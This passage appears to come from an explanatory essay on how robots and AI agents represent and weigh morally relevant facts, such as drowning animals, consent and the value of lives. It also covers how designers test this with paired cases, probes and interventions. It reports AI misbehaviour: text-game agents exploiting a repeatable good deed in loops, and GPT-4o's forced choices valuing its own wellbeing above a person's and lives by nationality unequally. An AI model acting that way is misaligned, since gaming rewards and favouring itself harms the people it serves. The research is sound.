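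One response is to train the encoder without any reward. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, warn that representations based on rewards may discard features that other tasks need. They study agents that maximise empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about:

$$\max_{p(z \mid s_0)} I(Z; S^{+} \mid s_0).$$

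$Z$ is the policy that the agent picks, $S^{+}$ is a state it later reaches from $s_0$, and $I$ is the information that $S^{+}$ gives about $Z$. Representations learned this way keep the facts that help distinguish the policies. Pulling a dog out of the river leads to a different future than leaving it in, so a robot that had learned both skills could keep track of the dog's condition even though nobody had put dogs in the reward function or on a list.

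But the same principle can discard moral status. In one of Bastankhah and colleagues' examples, two positions in a maze that differ only in wall colour share a representation of what the agent can do next, because the agent can do the same things in both. An unconscious dog and a barrel that float alike and weigh the same might share a representation for the same reason. The representation would then encode that the robot could lift something out of the water, but not whether it had a duty to do so.

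### Human-like representations

A representation also affects how widely an agent generalizes from what it learns. An agent that loses points for stealing sweets ought to expect that stealing money is bad too. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether agents learn more safely when they group actions as people do.

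Their main experiments don't let the agent learn a representation. They give it a table of similarities between actions, called a kernel, and the agent estimates the value of each action from its experience with similar ones. In the simplest case, the agent has tried one action $x$ and received the reward $y$ without noise. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, its estimate for a new action $x'$ is

$$\hat{y}(x') = k(x,x')\,y .$$

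Suppose the robot has lost 1 point for pushing a person off the bridge. If its table rates pushing a dog as 0.7 similar, it expects to lose 0.7 points and avoids pushing dogs from the start. If the rating is 0.1, it expects to lose only 0.1 points and may push a dog to save time.

The task is a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect later options. Wynn and colleagues began with simulated actions that had morality scores from −3 to 3. They built a perfect similarity table from these scores, then corrupted it by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones. In more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, agents with more accurate tables took fewer immoral actions (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80, depending on the method) and settled on the best action in fewer steps (−0.61 to −0.74). Agents whose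 tables were inaccurate enough did worse than a standard method that used no similarities.

For the next experiment, people rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper," on a scale from 0 to 100. Another 200 participants rated how similar the actions were. The agents' tables came from 20 language models, whose similarity judgements correlated with the participants' at between 0.06 and 0.40. Each agent spent 1,000 steps learning from half the actions, with ten to choose from at each step. It then had to choose among the other half without further learning. An action counted as bad if its morality score was below 50.

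| | Correlation of human-likeness with mean morality score | Correlation of human-likeness with number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| While learning | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| On new actions | 0.63 | −0.69 |

The 0.14 goes against the general pattern because it means agents with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions just below the cut-off of 50 and far fewer with scores near 0. That would still make them safer, because an action scoring 49 adds as much to the count of bad actions as one scoring 2.

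Language models differ in many ways besides their similarity to people, so a correlation across 20 of them is weak evidence about causes. Wynn and colleagues got more convincing evidence by gradually shifting each model's table towards the human one, which improved the results for every model. They also tried a deliberately irrelevant table, which treated descriptions as similar if they had similar lengths. An agent with that table took 594 bad actions in 1,000 steps of learning, compared with 38 for an agent with the human table. On new actions the figures were 438 and 18. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length table did better than the human one during learning.

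For new actions, their relation to the practised ones in the table mattered most. The table's agreement with people on pairs of a new and a practised action correlated with the mean score at 0.77, compared with 0.50 for pairs of practised actions. For a robot on a river, the equivalent is whether its representation puts a being it has never met close to the beings it has learned to protect.

But the experiment offers little evidence about animals, because only three of the 50 descriptions mention a live animal and none involves injuring one. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. If people like them think pushing a fish is nothing like pushing a person, a robot that uses a human-like table will also treat the two as entirely different.

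Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose actions themselves after reading a list of earlier actions and rewards. Most averaged less than one immoral action, and human-likeness made little difference (correlation −0.16). The models had presumably learned to avoid such actions from training on human preferences, so the task was too easy to show much about their representations.

### Teaching the robot a missing feature

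*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for people to supply a feature when they see that a robot lacks it. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table and passes over a laptop. The robot has features for keeping the cup upright and for its distance from the table, but none for the laptop.

1. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop.
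2. The robot estimates how well its features explain the push. It assumes that people choose a path $\tau$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the path's reward and a high $\beta$ means that people's choices fit the features well. Suppose there are only two paths, and the push moves the arm to one that scores 2 points lower. The probability of this choice is $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, which is 0.12 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.5 if $\beta$ is 0. The push is therefore evidence that $\beta$ is low.
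3. If the estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.
4. A neural network learns a feature $\phi$ that falls from about 1 to about 0 along each trace. Every pair of states on a trace provides a comparison, because the earlier state should have the higher value. The traces in the experiments had 39 states on average. A trace of that length gives 741 comparisons, and ten give more than 7,000.
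5. The robot adds the feature to its reward function with a weight of zero, uses the original push to adjust the weight, and plans a new path.

Teaching features separately produced a more accurate reward than learning the whole reward from demonstrations, with every amount of data that Bobu and colleagues tried. Twelve people who were new to the technique also taught useful features in a simulator, though all of them had a technical background and the researchers told them which features to teach. But *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that, in tests with a simulated human, a method combining these three kinds of feedback did better than feature teaching when a feature was missing.

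A warden on the river could push the robot away from a swan's nest to teach it to keep its distance. The robot would then avoid the nest as the arm avoids the laptop. But nothing in the traces would show that swans matter for their own sake, so the robot would not rescue one from a fishing net. Someone would still have to add swans to the table of moral statuses. The method also needs a raw state that includes the swan, and cannot recover the swan from an encoding that has lost it.

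A more basic limitation is that teaching starts only when someone corrects the robot. A person on the bridge can shout or push back when the robot behaves badly, but a drowning dog or a baby cannot, so the robot learns about them only if somebody else is watching and cares.

### What demonstrators leave out

People who teach by demonstration can also fail to show something they care about. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, and the robot cannot tell whether she was indifferent to the laptop or merely busy. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature $\phi_i$ its own level of attention $\beta_i$ as well as a weight $\theta_i$:

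$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

If either factor is close to zero, the feature has almost no effect on what the person does, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The robot therefore looks for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks the person to demonstrate the task again with those features in mind.

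In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, three new demonstrations after such a request improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Without guidance, new demonstrations made it worse by 0.018. Both changes were small, but the difference between them was statistically significant. The request always named the right feature, so the study tested only how people responded. Merker and colleagues tested the robot's ability to find the gap only in simulation.

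Their method needs a list of candidate features. They note that language models can write such lists, and they use one, GPT-5.2, to shorten theirs. They gave it eight features and asked it to pick those that a typical person would consider necessary for completing the task safely and successfully. Four of the eight were distractors that the filter was meant to remove: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. On a river, the filter could also remove ducks, because the package arrives safely whatever happens to them. The robot would then never ask about ducks, no matter how much its owner's distance from them varied. Designers who use such a filter should ask the model who might be harmed as well as what the task requires.

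Demonstrations can also mislead a robot when the demonstrator sees the scene differently from the robot. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. A robot that ignores those concepts will draw systematically wrong conclusions about people's values.

Suppose a woman walks through some reeds and tramples a nest. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she cares about nests. If she cares and has noticed the nest, she avoids it nine times out of ten, and otherwise she walks straight on. A robot that assumes she noticed it lowers the probability that she cares to

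$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.09 .$$

If it allows a 0.5 chance that she mistook the nest for a heap of reeds, the probability falls only to 0.35. (All these numbers are invented.) Rane and colleagues propose reasoning jointly about a person's concepts and values in this way, and report experiments in which people reasoned about others similarly.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. For moral status, an agent should sometimes understand a person's concepts without adopting them. For example, a fisherman may have no concept of a crab in pain. The robot needs to know this to interpret what he does, but it should keep its own record of the crab's condition.

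### Moral scores in text games

Text adventure games have provided another test of machine-made moral features, because an agent can do almost anything a player can type. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the Jiminy Cricket environment, which contains 25 such games. People labeled actions in the games as good or bad, rated the degree from 1 to 3, and noted whether each action affected the player or someone else.

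Two bachelor's theses from a joint project at Delft describe how the original moral agent worked. GPT-2, an early language model, suggested actions, and a network estimated how much progress each would bring. A second language model estimated how immoral each action was. As Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, explains, the agent then used the adjusted value

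$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau],$$

where $Q(c,a)$ is the expected progress from action $a$ in context $c$, and $f(a)$ is the immorality score. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty $\gamma$ if the score is above the threshold $\tau$. According to Timmerman (2023), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, this reduced immoral behaviour relative to progress by 37 per cent. Both the moral agent and the one without a penalty completed only about 3.5 per cent of the games, so neither got far enough to meet many of the moral choices.

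Timmerman and Lubbers replaced the single score with five numbers, one for each category in psychology's moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Trying to break a lock, for instance, scores $(0,-2,0,-2,0)$, because it is unfair and defies authority. Designers can then penalise cruelty more heavily than disobedience.

They first looked for a program that could produce these scores. In Timmerman's test, one program detected 10 of 465 morally significant actions, and another detected one. The better program added up scores from a list of words, so anyone could trace its results, but Lubbers notes that it would count "Killing is bad" as immoral. Five students therefore annotated one game by hand, the murder mystery *Suspect*.

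| Agent | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral scores | 2.91 | 1.62% |
| All five scores, equal weight | 0.26 | 0% |
| Care only | 1.38 | 2.77% |

These are Timmerman's results for agents that always chose the action with the highest value. Each comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly luck. The care agent's good result is also misleading, because dancing with someone earned a point for care and the agent kept dancing instead of doing anything harmful. An agent that considered only loyalty repeatedly tried to climb into a telephone and hit its head. Lubbers gave the moral scores a weight of 100,000 and found that agents were almost certain to get stuck in loops like these. Agents can exploit a repeatable good deed here as easily as they can exploit repeated rescues on the bridge.

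The five numbers record the kind of wrongdoing but not the victim, and GenEth's degrees of harm have the same limitation. Hitting your own head in the telephone scores $(-1,0,0,0,0)$. A light blow to another person's head could get the same score, although the original annotation would have distinguished the two.

A program that reads only the action can also miss the harm. In one game, lighting candles with a match counts as immoral because the room explodes and kills the player. No program can infer the explosion from the words "light candles with match", however well it understands morality. Newer language models should recognise far more harmful actions than the programs of 2023 did, but they too need information about the room.

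### Learned and hand-written features

A hand-written list leaves out whatever its designers overlooked, such as otters. An encoder may represent an otter that nobody thought of, but it can also drop one that has no effect on the reward or on what the robot can control. Adding more data improves the list only if someone searches the data for new entities, and it fixes the encoder's omissions only if the training objective changes too.

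Hand-written features are much easier to inspect. A judge can cite the label "a dog is drowning" but has nothing to cite in a list of 50 numbers from an encoder. The features that people teach by moving a robot arm fall somewhere in between. Bobu and colleagues plotted theirs as coloured maps of the space around the arm, so participants could see whether the robot had learned the right distance. It is hard to imagine such a map for consent or a promise, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort.

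Learned features also carry biases that are harder to find. Critics can read and object to a written rule that only persons count, but a representation that copies human similarity judgements contains people's attitudes without any written rule to inspect. Wynn and colleagues found that human-like tables helped agents learn compassion and fairness, but also which actions raise someone's social status. The correlation between how human-like a table was and how well the agent performed on new actions was 0.55 for status and 0.63 for morality. A human-like representation thus makes it easier to learn what people value, whether or not those values should guide a robot.

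For a robot that can hurt or rescue others, the safest arrangement is probably a hand-written core inside a learned representation. The core would hold the kind, position and condition of every entity the robot detects, including those with a moral weight of zero. Designers could train the encoder $\phi$ to preserve this core by adding a term to its training objective:

$$J = J_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j \ell\big(g_j(\phi(s)),\, y_j\big).$$

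$J_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the ordinary task, $y_j$ is an entry in the core, $g_j$ is a small network that predicts the entry from the encoding, and $\ell$ measures its error. As long as $\lambda$ is above zero, encoding a drowning dog the same way as a swimming one increases the loss, even if the reward function gives dogs no weight. If the designers later give dogs a positive weight, they can retrain the policy and keep the encoder. They would still need labelled images of dogs in trouble, and they would still need the "unknown animal" category for otters.

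## Testing whether the agent tracks the right things

A robot can do the right thing because of the wrong fact. It might rescue people because they splash, and leave someone who is sinking quietly. Ordinary tests will not reveal this if nearly everyone in them splashes. Designers can find out which facts a robot responds to by changing those facts one at a time, by making the robot give up more to do the right thing, or by examining the numbers inside its network. Researchers have tried versions of these tests on small simulated agents and language models.

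### Paired cases

A paired case consists of two scenes that differ in one fact. Judges first decide what the robot ought to do in each scene. The right action changes if the fact is relevant there and otherwise stays the same. The robot passes if it takes the right action in both scenes.

Scoring pairs is stricter than scoring scenes. Suppose the robot should continue its delivery in one scene of each pair and rescue someone in the other. A robot that always delivers gets half the scenes right but passes no pairs. A robot that chooses at random also gets half the scenes right, and passes a quarter of the pairs.

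The score sheet below shows invented results for six pairs of scenes. It records the robot's actions, whether the robot's state differs between the two scenes, and whether the robot has the right priorities in both.

| Fact changed | Should the action change? | State differs? | Right priorities in both? | Right action in both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water is empty, or a person is drowning | yes | yes | yes | yes | pass |
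| Person on the bridge lets the robot squeeze past, or asks it to wait | yes | no | no | no | missing feature |
| Water is empty, or a dog is drowning | yes | yes | no | no | wrong weight |
| Person stands on the west bridge, or on the east bridge | yes | yes | yes | no | bad policy |
| Drowning person is an executive, or homeless | no | no | yes | yes | pass |
| Drowning person wears a red coat, or a black one | no | yes | yes | no | bad policy |

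In the second pair, the robot squeezes past both times because its state has no record of consent, so the designers have to add one. In the third, the state includes the label "a dog is drowning", but the reward for rescuing a dog is smaller than the loss from a late package. The designers should change the reward, or the rule's ranking if the robot reasons with rules.

In the fourth pair, the robot recognises that it must not push anyone but still pushes the person on the east bridge, so it needs more training with people on both bridges. Dargasz's bridge-guarding network failed this way when she moved a standing person to another bridge. In the last pair, the robot sets out to rescue both people but reaches only the one in red. If its camera had missed the black coat, the state would have contained no drowning person, and the designers would have had to repair the detector instead.

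Anderson and Anderson diagnose disagreements among ethicists in a similar way. The ethicists may have different features in mind, assign different degrees to the same features, or weigh the features differently. Designers should settle such disagreements before they use a pair. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the robot or the judge made the mistake.

One pair of scenes is often not enough to test whether the robot tracks a fact. A drowning timer makes no difference when the robot has time to save everyone, so designers have to test it in scenes where time is short. They also have to separate facts that usually occur together. To find out whether the robot responds to drowning or to splashing, they can compare a drowning person who splashes with one who doesn't, and a splashing person who is drowning with one who is playing. A robot that responds only to splashing fails both tests.

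### The Ethical Turing Test

Researchers more often test whether an agent agrees with experts. Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth, the program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts, with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. It adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine can think by comparing its answers with a person's. Ethicists and the program each choose the better action in the same dilemmas.

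The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. The ethicist who worked on the project agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, an average of 85 per cent. Most of the disagreement was about whether a health care worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment.

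About 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles. The program was bound to give the project's verdict on those, so they test only whether other ethicists share that verdict. The remaining questions, about 11 with 55 answers, test whether the program can judge new cases. If all 17 disagreements had concerned these new questions, agreement on them would have been only 69 per cent.

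The questions also described each dilemma in words, and GenEth uses scores that people assigned to the actions. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a car could recognise a bale of hay in the road or tell whether its driver can still stop. Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability as "meta-features", which affect a feature's value at a given moment. They leave these to other parts of the system.

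Agreement also doesn't show that the program and the ethicists relied on the same fact. Some of the test questions could have helped check this. In one training case, the driver greatly exceeds the speed limit, and in a new question the driver exceeds it only mildly. In another training case, a driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind, and a new question leaves out the vehicle. Scoring these as pairs would have shown whether the program's answers changed where the ethicists' did. But even a perfect score on pairs would show only that the program follows these five ethicists, who could all be wrong.

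### Moral gridworlds

A robot also has to act on its judgements, and the philosopher Julia Haas has proposed studying this in small simulated worlds called moral gridworlds. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes one in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. This gridworld draws on the ultimatum game, an experiment from behavioural economics in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

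An agent may learn to offer equal shares in this game even if it is rewarded only for profit. Suppose it can offer 5 of its 10 coins, which everyone accepts, or 2 coins, which people accept 40 per cent of the time. Offering 5 coins earns it 5, while offering 2 earns it $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$ on average. We could test for this by taking away the other player's right to refuse. An agent rewarded only for profit would learn to keep all 10 coins, while one with a reward for fairness might continue to share.

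*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark for agents that make a series of decisions. It evaluates "hierarchical" moral alignment, in which some moral requirements take priority over others.

### Helping as the cost rises

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, including Haas, reasoned that someone who helps for a moral reason should be less easily put off as helping becomes more demanding. In their example, two people volunteer for a charity, one to help the community and the other to impress a date. If the date leaves, the second volunteer goes home. Even a sincere volunteer will stop if the shifts become long enough, but usually later than someone with another motive.

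Mao and colleagues built a simulated orchard with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick and digest any fruit but can't tell red from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails in 70 per cent of its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs. They counted an event as help if the short agent tried and failed to grasp a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked the fruit and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

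To make helping a greater sacrifice, the researchers put the red and yellow fruit in separate areas with a desert between them. Crossing the desert takes time, during which the tall agent can't eat. The desert was 0 to 15 cells wide in training and up to 20 in the test, when the agents' networks no longer changed.

The tall agent received its own reward for eating, minus a penalty for being better off than its partner:

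$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0).$$

Here $\tilde r$ is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade, and $\beta$ sets how much inequality matters. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with $\beta$ at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, the agent with $\beta$ at 0.75 consistently helped more than the one at 0.5, and the one at 0.25 stopped helping as soon as helping required more sacrifice.

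This looks like a difference in moral motivation, but Mao and colleagues say they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. An agent might keep helping because its behaviour is inflexible. Ruling this out would require showing that the agent does respond to rising costs when it does something morally neutral, which they did not test. They doubt that these agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed.

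The reward function suggests another explanation. Consider a simplified version that counts each fruit once, and suppose the tall agent is well ahead. If it gives up $k$ fruits in order to get one to its partner, its reward changes by

$$-k + \beta(k+1) = \beta - k(1-\beta).$$

Helping therefore increases the agent's reward as long as $k$ is below $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 3 fruits for the first agent, 1 for the second and a third of a fruit for the last. Agents that simply maximise this reward would be expected to produce results in this order. While the tall agent is ahead, the formula also reduces the effect of its own losses on its reward, because its lead shrinks too. Giving up a fruit lowers the first agent's reward by only 0.25 points, but the last agent's by 0.75. The first agent may thus tolerate long walks of any kind. In the experiment, the running totals penalise the same lead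 over many steps, which changes the break-even points and makes this effect stronger.

A wider desert also makes the other side harder to see. The agents see only 9 cells ahead, 5 to each side and 1 behind, so a tall agent on the far side of a 20-cell desert can't see its partner fail to pick a fruit. It may stop helping because it can't see that its partner needs help, rather than because the crossing is longer. Finally, each value of $\beta$ had only one agent, so some of the difference could be luck in training.

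Designers could run a fairer version of the test on the river. They would measure how long a delay the robot accepts to rescue someone and how long a delay it accepts to collect an extra package, telling it exactly where to go in both cases. If only the first delay is long, general inflexibility can't explain the rescue. The robot should still take some downsides of helping into account. For example, it shouldn't push someone off the bridge to return a lost umbrella.

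### Moral weights implied by forced choices

If designers let a language model decide what the robot should do, they may introduce moral weights that nobody entered in a table. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated such weights from models' choices. They gave a model two descriptions, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

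A model's answers to the same question can vary, so they gave each outcome a utility drawn from a normal distribution. Let $d$ be the mean utility of outcome $x$ minus that of outcome $y$, and let $v$ be the sum of their two variances. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the formula fits the observed choices. To compare kinds of life, Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a curve for $N$ lives of each kind $X$:

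$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X .$$

Suppose the curve is $\ln N$ for the first kind and $\ln N - 1.6$ for the second. The model values $N_1$ lives of the first kind and $N_2$ of the second equally if

$$\ln N_1 = \ln N_2 - 1.6, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{N_2}{N_1} = e^{1.6} \approx 4.95 .$$

One life of the first kind is therefore worth about five of the second. If all the variances are 1, a model choosing between one life of each kind picks the first with probability $\Phi(1.6/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.87$. It picks each option about half the time when the choice is between one life of the first kind and five of the second.

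The exchange rate is constant here because both curves have the same slope. If the second curve were $0.8 \ln N - 1.6$, one life of the first kind would equal about 7 of the second, but a hundred would equal about 2,340, or 23 each. A single published rate can therefore be misleading, because the rate may change with the number of lives compared.

These exchange rates also don't work like the moral weights in a sum of interests. If the utility of saving $N$ people is $\ln N$, a gamble with an even chance of saving 1 or 100 people is worth only as much as saving 10 people for certain, because $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 100 = \ln 10$. Adding up lives would value the gamble at 50.5 lives. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value gambles at close to the average utility of their outcomes, so a model with this utility curve would tend to prefer saving 11 people for certain. If a designer copied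 the model's exchange rates into a robot that sums interests, the robot would take the gamble.

In their results, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and that one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christians'. The choices also ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. Larger models were more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$.

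These numbers may reflect something other than the value of a life. The prompt calls the options "observations about the state of the world", so a report that people survived in one country may also suggest how much danger they faced. Mazeika has since said that the exchange rates are much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer.

### Rankings of species

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same method to study how language models rank animals. They asked seven newer models to choose between saving different numbers of people of various religions or nationalities, or of animals of various species. They also asked the models to choose between government policies. They fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict others. For animals, the predictions were right between 92 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the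 model, so each model had a fairly stable ranking of species.

A model could consistently rank a chimpanzee above a shrimp because the chimpanzee probably has more to lose, so a stable ranking doesn't prove bias between species. Paired cases can test for bias more directly. A tester could describe two animals with the same lifespan, ability to suffer and social life, and change only the name from "dog" to "pig". If the model still gives up five pigs to save one dog, either the name directly affects its choices or the model discounts the description. Asking it to estimate how much each animal would suffer would help distinguish these explanations.

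### Order, wording and context

When a model has no clear preference, the order of the options can determine its answer. In these cases, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcomes the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders then gives each outcome a probability of one half.

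But a model that did not weigh the outcomes at all would produce the same average. Changing the numbers is one way to tell the two apart. A model that is indifferent between one life of the first kind and five of the second should clearly prefer fifty of the second to one of the first. If it still answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, it isn't trading off lives, at least in this comparison.

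The order of options also affects other kinds of choice. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features such as a view. The estimates for the three larger models stayed similar when the options were swapped, although some order bias remained. In smaller models the bias was so strong that the researchers could not fit their statistical model.

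Rewording a question should not change the agent's answer if the meaning stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from these versions correlated strongly. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with the choices they make in more detailed situations, including pairs that describe the same medical outcome in different terms.

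Mazeika and colleagues' changes all left the model's task the same. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models could reason before they chose. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the task changed the results far more than paraphrasing or randomness did.

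The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across contexts, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of 5 to 1 in one context could therefore be about 2 to 1 or 12 to 1 in another. In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Their choices differed significantly between two contexts in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least sensitive, so greater capability did not make these preferences more stable.

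A moral weight measured with a question that gives no context may therefore not apply when the model is controlling a robot. Designers need to repeat the test using the robot's actual instructions, changing one fact at a time. Context can reasonably change the weight when the task supplies relevant facts, but the weight given to a life shouldn't depend on whether the model is writing a video script or an essay.

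Designers can also check whether several exchange rates are consistent with each other. If a model treats one person as equal to five dogs and one dog as equal to two rabbits, it should treat one person as equal to ten rabbits. If it answers four when asked directly, no single set of moral weights can explain all three answers. Similarly, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce models' numerical judgements about what a user would prefer, and finds that it cannot.

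### From choices to behaviour

Even a consistent preference may have little effect outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The prompts formed paired cases that differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking.

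Other language models judged the results without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could detect better work, because telling the models doing the work how important it was to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8 per cent. Offering a harmful outcome, compared with offering nothing, lowered it to 40.5 per cent.

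This suggests that the rankings do not act as incentives, but they could still affect decisions. A robot's controller that works no harder for a dog than for a pig can still do damage if it chooses the dog whenever both need help. Zhou and Ackerman mention another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. The informative test for the bridge robot is a simulated rescue in which the model has to act.

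If the weights turn out to be wrong, designers can train the model to choose differently. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on United States census data, and trained a small model to match their votes. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The citizens were all simulated, and only six voted on each question. The test also used the same kind of forced choice as the training, so it gives little evidence about how the model would act in a rescue.

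### Probes and interventions

Behaviour alone may not show why a robot failed. If a learned encoder turns the scene into 50 numbers, the designers can't tell just by looking at them whether one represents a drowning dog. The lists for two scenes will almost always differ slightly, even if the difference has nothing to do with the dog.

A linear probe tests whether someone could recover the fact from these numbers. The designers collect the network's internal numbers $h$ for many scenes, label each scene, and fit a weighted sum:

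$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b .$$

Researchers then test the probe on scenes they did not use to fit it. If it can distinguish drowning dogs from swimming ones, the network's internal numbers contain information about the difference. Because the probe only computes a weighted sum of these numbers, it can do little of the processing needed to recognise a dog.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a language model's utilities from its activations as it read a description of an outcome. The probes did better on larger models, where their predictions came close to the utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This is evidence that the models encode something related to how they rank outcomes, but it does not show whether they represent the victim, the harm or the victim's ability to suffer, because any of these could affect the ranking.

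A probe for victims needs more carefully chosen pairs of sentences. A probe that distinguishes "the dog is drowning" from "the dog is swimming" may only detect the word "drowning". "The man pushed the dog" and "the dog pushed the man" contain the same words but have different victims, so a probe that only detects words can't tell them apart. The designers should also train the probe on some animals and test it on others. If it works for dogs but fails for otters, it probably hasn't found a general representation of who is being harmed.

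Even a perfect probe does not show that the robot uses the information. Suppose $h_1$ is 1 if a person is drowning and $h_2$ is 1 if a dog is drowning, and both are otherwise 0. The robot's network gives a rescue the score

$$2h_1 + 0h_2$$

and gives the delivery a score of 1. A probe can read the dog's condition from $h_2$ without error, but the robot delivers its package whether the dog is drowning or not. The hand-written core suggested for learned encoders creates exactly this possibility. Training forces the encoder to preserve every dog's condition, so a probe for it will succeed even if the policy gives dogs no weight.

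An intervention tests whether the network uses an internal number by changing that number and running the rest of the network. Changing $h_2$ from 0 to 1 leaves the rescue score at 0, so the robot continues its delivery. Changing $h_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the score to 2, and the robot goes to the rescue. The robot's choice therefore depends on $h_1$ and not on $h_2$, at least in this scene. Mazeika and colleagues do not include this step in their probing and leave direct changes to a model's representations to future work.

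Interventions can mislead too. If the network keeps a second copy of $h_1$ in $h_3$ and scores a rescue as $2\max(h_1, h_3)$, erasing $h_1$ while someone is drowning doesn't change the score, because $h_3$ is still 1. The designers might conclude that the robot doesn't use the fact, even though it can use either copy. An artificial value can also put the network into a state that never occurs in practice, where its behaviour reveals little about how it normally works. Copying the numbers from one scene of a paired case into the other is safer, since both sets come from real scenes.

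These methods can complete the score sheet for a robot with a learned state. If the robot ignores a drowning dog and no probe can find the dog's condition in its state, the encoder has probably discarded that information, and the designers need to retrain it. If a probe finds the condition but copying it from the other scene doesn't change the robot's choice, the fault is more likely in the policy or the reward, and the designers can start there.
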